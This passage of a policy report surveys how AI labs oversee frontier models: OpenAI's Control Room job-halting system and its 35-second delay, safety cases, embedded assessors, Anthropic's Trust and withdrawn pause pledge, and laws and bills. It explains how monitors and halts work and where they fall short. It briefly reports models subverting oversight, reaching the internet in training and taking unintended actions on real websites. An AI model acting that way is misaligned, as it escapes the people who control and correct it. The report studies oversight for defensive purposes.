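OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running across its research computers and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. By November 2026 the system covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company was extending it to others, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI"控制室* (2026).

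Each job must regularly request permission to run a model. If the monitoring system identifies a dangerous job, it sends the job's number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The software then denies the job's next request. This can take up to 35 seconds because computers briefly store earlier permissions, a delay OpenAI is trying to remove.

Finding a problem can take far longer than stopping it. If monitors take 30 minutes to raise an alert and staff spend another 30 minutes investigating, a dangerous job could run for an hour before the 35-second shutdown begins. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI has removed this wait for one kind of danger by having monitors automatically stop the job if they detect that a model in training has reached the internet.

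Control Room also refuses all requests if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. At TD Bank, by contrast, customers' payments went through whether or not the software had checked them. If Control Room stops working, research stops too, so managers have a strong reason to repair it quickly. They would also have a reason to exempt urgent projects, and norms could start to drift that way. A public count of exemptions and restarts would help show whether the system keeps its authority.

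### Safety cases before training

A halt system can interrupt a job, but a safety case should explain why the job is safe enough to start. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a lab should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

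Developers can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. For example, a lab might show that a model fails every test of breaking into computers. If the next model passes those tests, the lab needs a new argument, perhaps that the model can't reach any computers worth attacking. The evidence for this new argument must cover the network and the monitors as well as the model.

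A rule that no run can start without an accepted safety case would tie the pace of development to the pace of safety work, much as an error budget ties new features to reliability. The rule's strength would depend on who accepts the case. Wells Fargo had to defend its repairs before a panel that could send them back. If a lab's researchers write a safety case and their own manager approves it, the approval could become a formality when a deadline is tight.

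OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems can behave unexpectedly at each new level of ability.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would examine its work from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) describes their assignments in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give details of two of these assignments.

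| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, who can publicly explain the limits on their work |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
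| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes several researchers who think the programme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. Transluce itself wrote that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

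OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but called it a retreat from Altman's promise.

The restrictions on publication may matter as much as those on access. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Those results could be among the most important, because harm can occur before release. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the uncensored findings, so OpenAI's executives can't keep bad results from the committee, but the public won't know whether it acts on them.

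The number of assessors can't grow as fast as the number of agents in a lab, but assessors can check a random sample of the agents' tasks. If they examine 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and find no violations, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one task in 1,000 contains a violation they would recognise, whether the agents completed a million tasks or a hundred million. But one violation per 1,000 tasks would still mean 100,000 violations in a hundred million, and the sample could easily miss a single serious break-in. Random checks are therefore better at measuring common misbehaviour than at preventing a rare disaster.

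Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for its staff and for any additional access. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which makes obstruction more visible. The programme is too new to show how OpenAI will treat an assessor who reaches a damaging conclusion.

### Anthropic's Trust and its withdrawn promise

Anthropic's main structural safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose a majority of the company's directors. The trust doesn't need more staff to keep this power as the company grows, and it has used it, for example to appoint Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. But appointing directors is a slow way to influence a training run that could go wrong within hours, and the appointments don't show whether those directors would delay a profitable model.

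The founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, with the Trust taking over only once enough of them have left. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a sound general governance body than one focused on AI safety. The Trust may therefore offer more protection against outside shareholders than against founders who want to move quickly.

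Anthropic once had a more direct safeguard, a commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that AI companies' policies shared in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while less careful developers continued.

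This argument is strongest for long pauses. A lab that stops for a year may lose its customers and its influence over the rest of the industry, but one that stops for two weeks probably loses little. OpenAI's pauses were short, and it remained one of the leading labs. Anthropic could have promised short pauses after specific warning signs while refusing to stop for long on its own.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement in November 2026 calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week. The signatories objected that Anthropic warns about AI systems that improve themselves while racing to build them first, and the organisers also cited Anthropic's withdrawn commitment. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus partly supports the signatories' objection, since Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its competitors if it didn't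 automate the improvement of its models.

Anthropic says its commitment to safety hasn't changed. After OpenAI's August pause, Anthropic said its safeguards prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The disclosure makes the August statement look too confident, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic should have paused training.

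Whatever the merits of its reasons, Anthropic was able to withdraw a safeguard that its customers and employees may have relied on. A promise gives little protection against competitive pressure if the company can cancel it when competition increases. OpenAI now wants shared thresholds at which every lab would have to prove that its safeguards work before continuing, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). That would address Anthropic's worry about acting alone, but the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how to pass the first check.

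### What labs' safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the written safety frameworks of 12 companies with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each company on 65 weighted criteria and recorded the passage and reasoning behind each score. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

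| Area | Median score | Score for a company that copied the best commitment on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance includes internal audit, board oversight and risk culture, as well as who makes decisions and who can challenge them. It had the widest gap between the typical framework and what companies could achieve by adopting one another's commitments. Those commitments already existed, so technical uncertainty can't explain why so few companies had adopted them. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, whereas measuring the risks of AI may require new methods.

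Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. These omissions are important because strong risk officers and independent boards were among the safeguards with the best evidence at banks.

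The companies' written policies were often too vague to bind anyone. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development, and didn't make clear who could veto a decision. Several judged their risks relative to those of competitors. If each lab accepts slightly more risk because another lab has done so, standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its written policy. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification.

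The scores measure documents, not daily practice. A company could have good internal auditors without mentioning them, or a detailed policy that nobody follows, as Uber did with its rules on phones. The scoring also involved judgement, and focused more on whether a commitment existed than on how good it was. The assessment predates Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment and OpenAI's new controls, so both companies' scores could now differ.

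### Laws already in force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. The framework must describe the governance practices that ensure staff carry it out. Developers must also publish a justification for any material change to the framework and give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers. The law doesn't require an internal audit team or give safety staff a veto.

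A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The rule may also encourage vague promises, because a commitment to pause within an hour is easier to violate than a commitment to consider pausing.

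The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice and submitting a framework to the EU's AI Office. The code is more specific than SB 53 about governance. It asks companies to assign responsibility for managing risks, overseeing that work and independently checking it, which resembles the three lines model. Companies must also give the people responsible adequate resources and promote a healthy risk culture, for example by not retaliating against staff who raise concerns.

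The EU's requirement for adequate resources addresses fast growth most directly, because a safety team that was large enough last year may be too small this year. The EU's maximum fine is also far larger, at 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026, but regulators will still have to decide how many staff or how much independence is enough.

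OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the California and EU rules. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its approach and says some of its internal practices go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company assesses this framework at least once a year and considers updating reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

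Those intervals are long for a company whose revenue triples in a year. OpenAI must revise a report sooner if a model's abilities change or a new use increases its risks. This requirement is more useful than a fixed schedule, as long as someone notices the change.

### Proposals to limit the pace of development

Several proposals in the US Congress would go further, but none had become law by early December 2026. The news site Transformer compared three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The magazine Reason described a fourth, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in November.

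| Proposal | What it would do | Would it limit the pace of development? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Set up evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Only if the government blocked a model |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | It could delay releases |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by models | Yes, the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
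| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning signs | Yes, it would also pause advanced development |

Of these safeguards, the SAFE AI Act most resembles the growth caps on N26 and Wells Fargo. Executives couldn't cancel a legal limit. It would apply to every lab in the country, which partly answers Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, but it wouldn't bind labs in China or elsewhere. Companies would also find it harder to restrict the Act's government evaluators than the assessors OpenAI invited.

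Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter, which is unlikely, it would be about nine times as large by then. The law would have to suit labs quite different from those its drafters know.

A limit on capabilities would also be harder to check than a limit on customers. Regulators could measure the computing power used to train a model, but developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. A model could get better at breaking into computers without predicting ordinary text much better, so regulators would also need to test for the specific abilities they fear.
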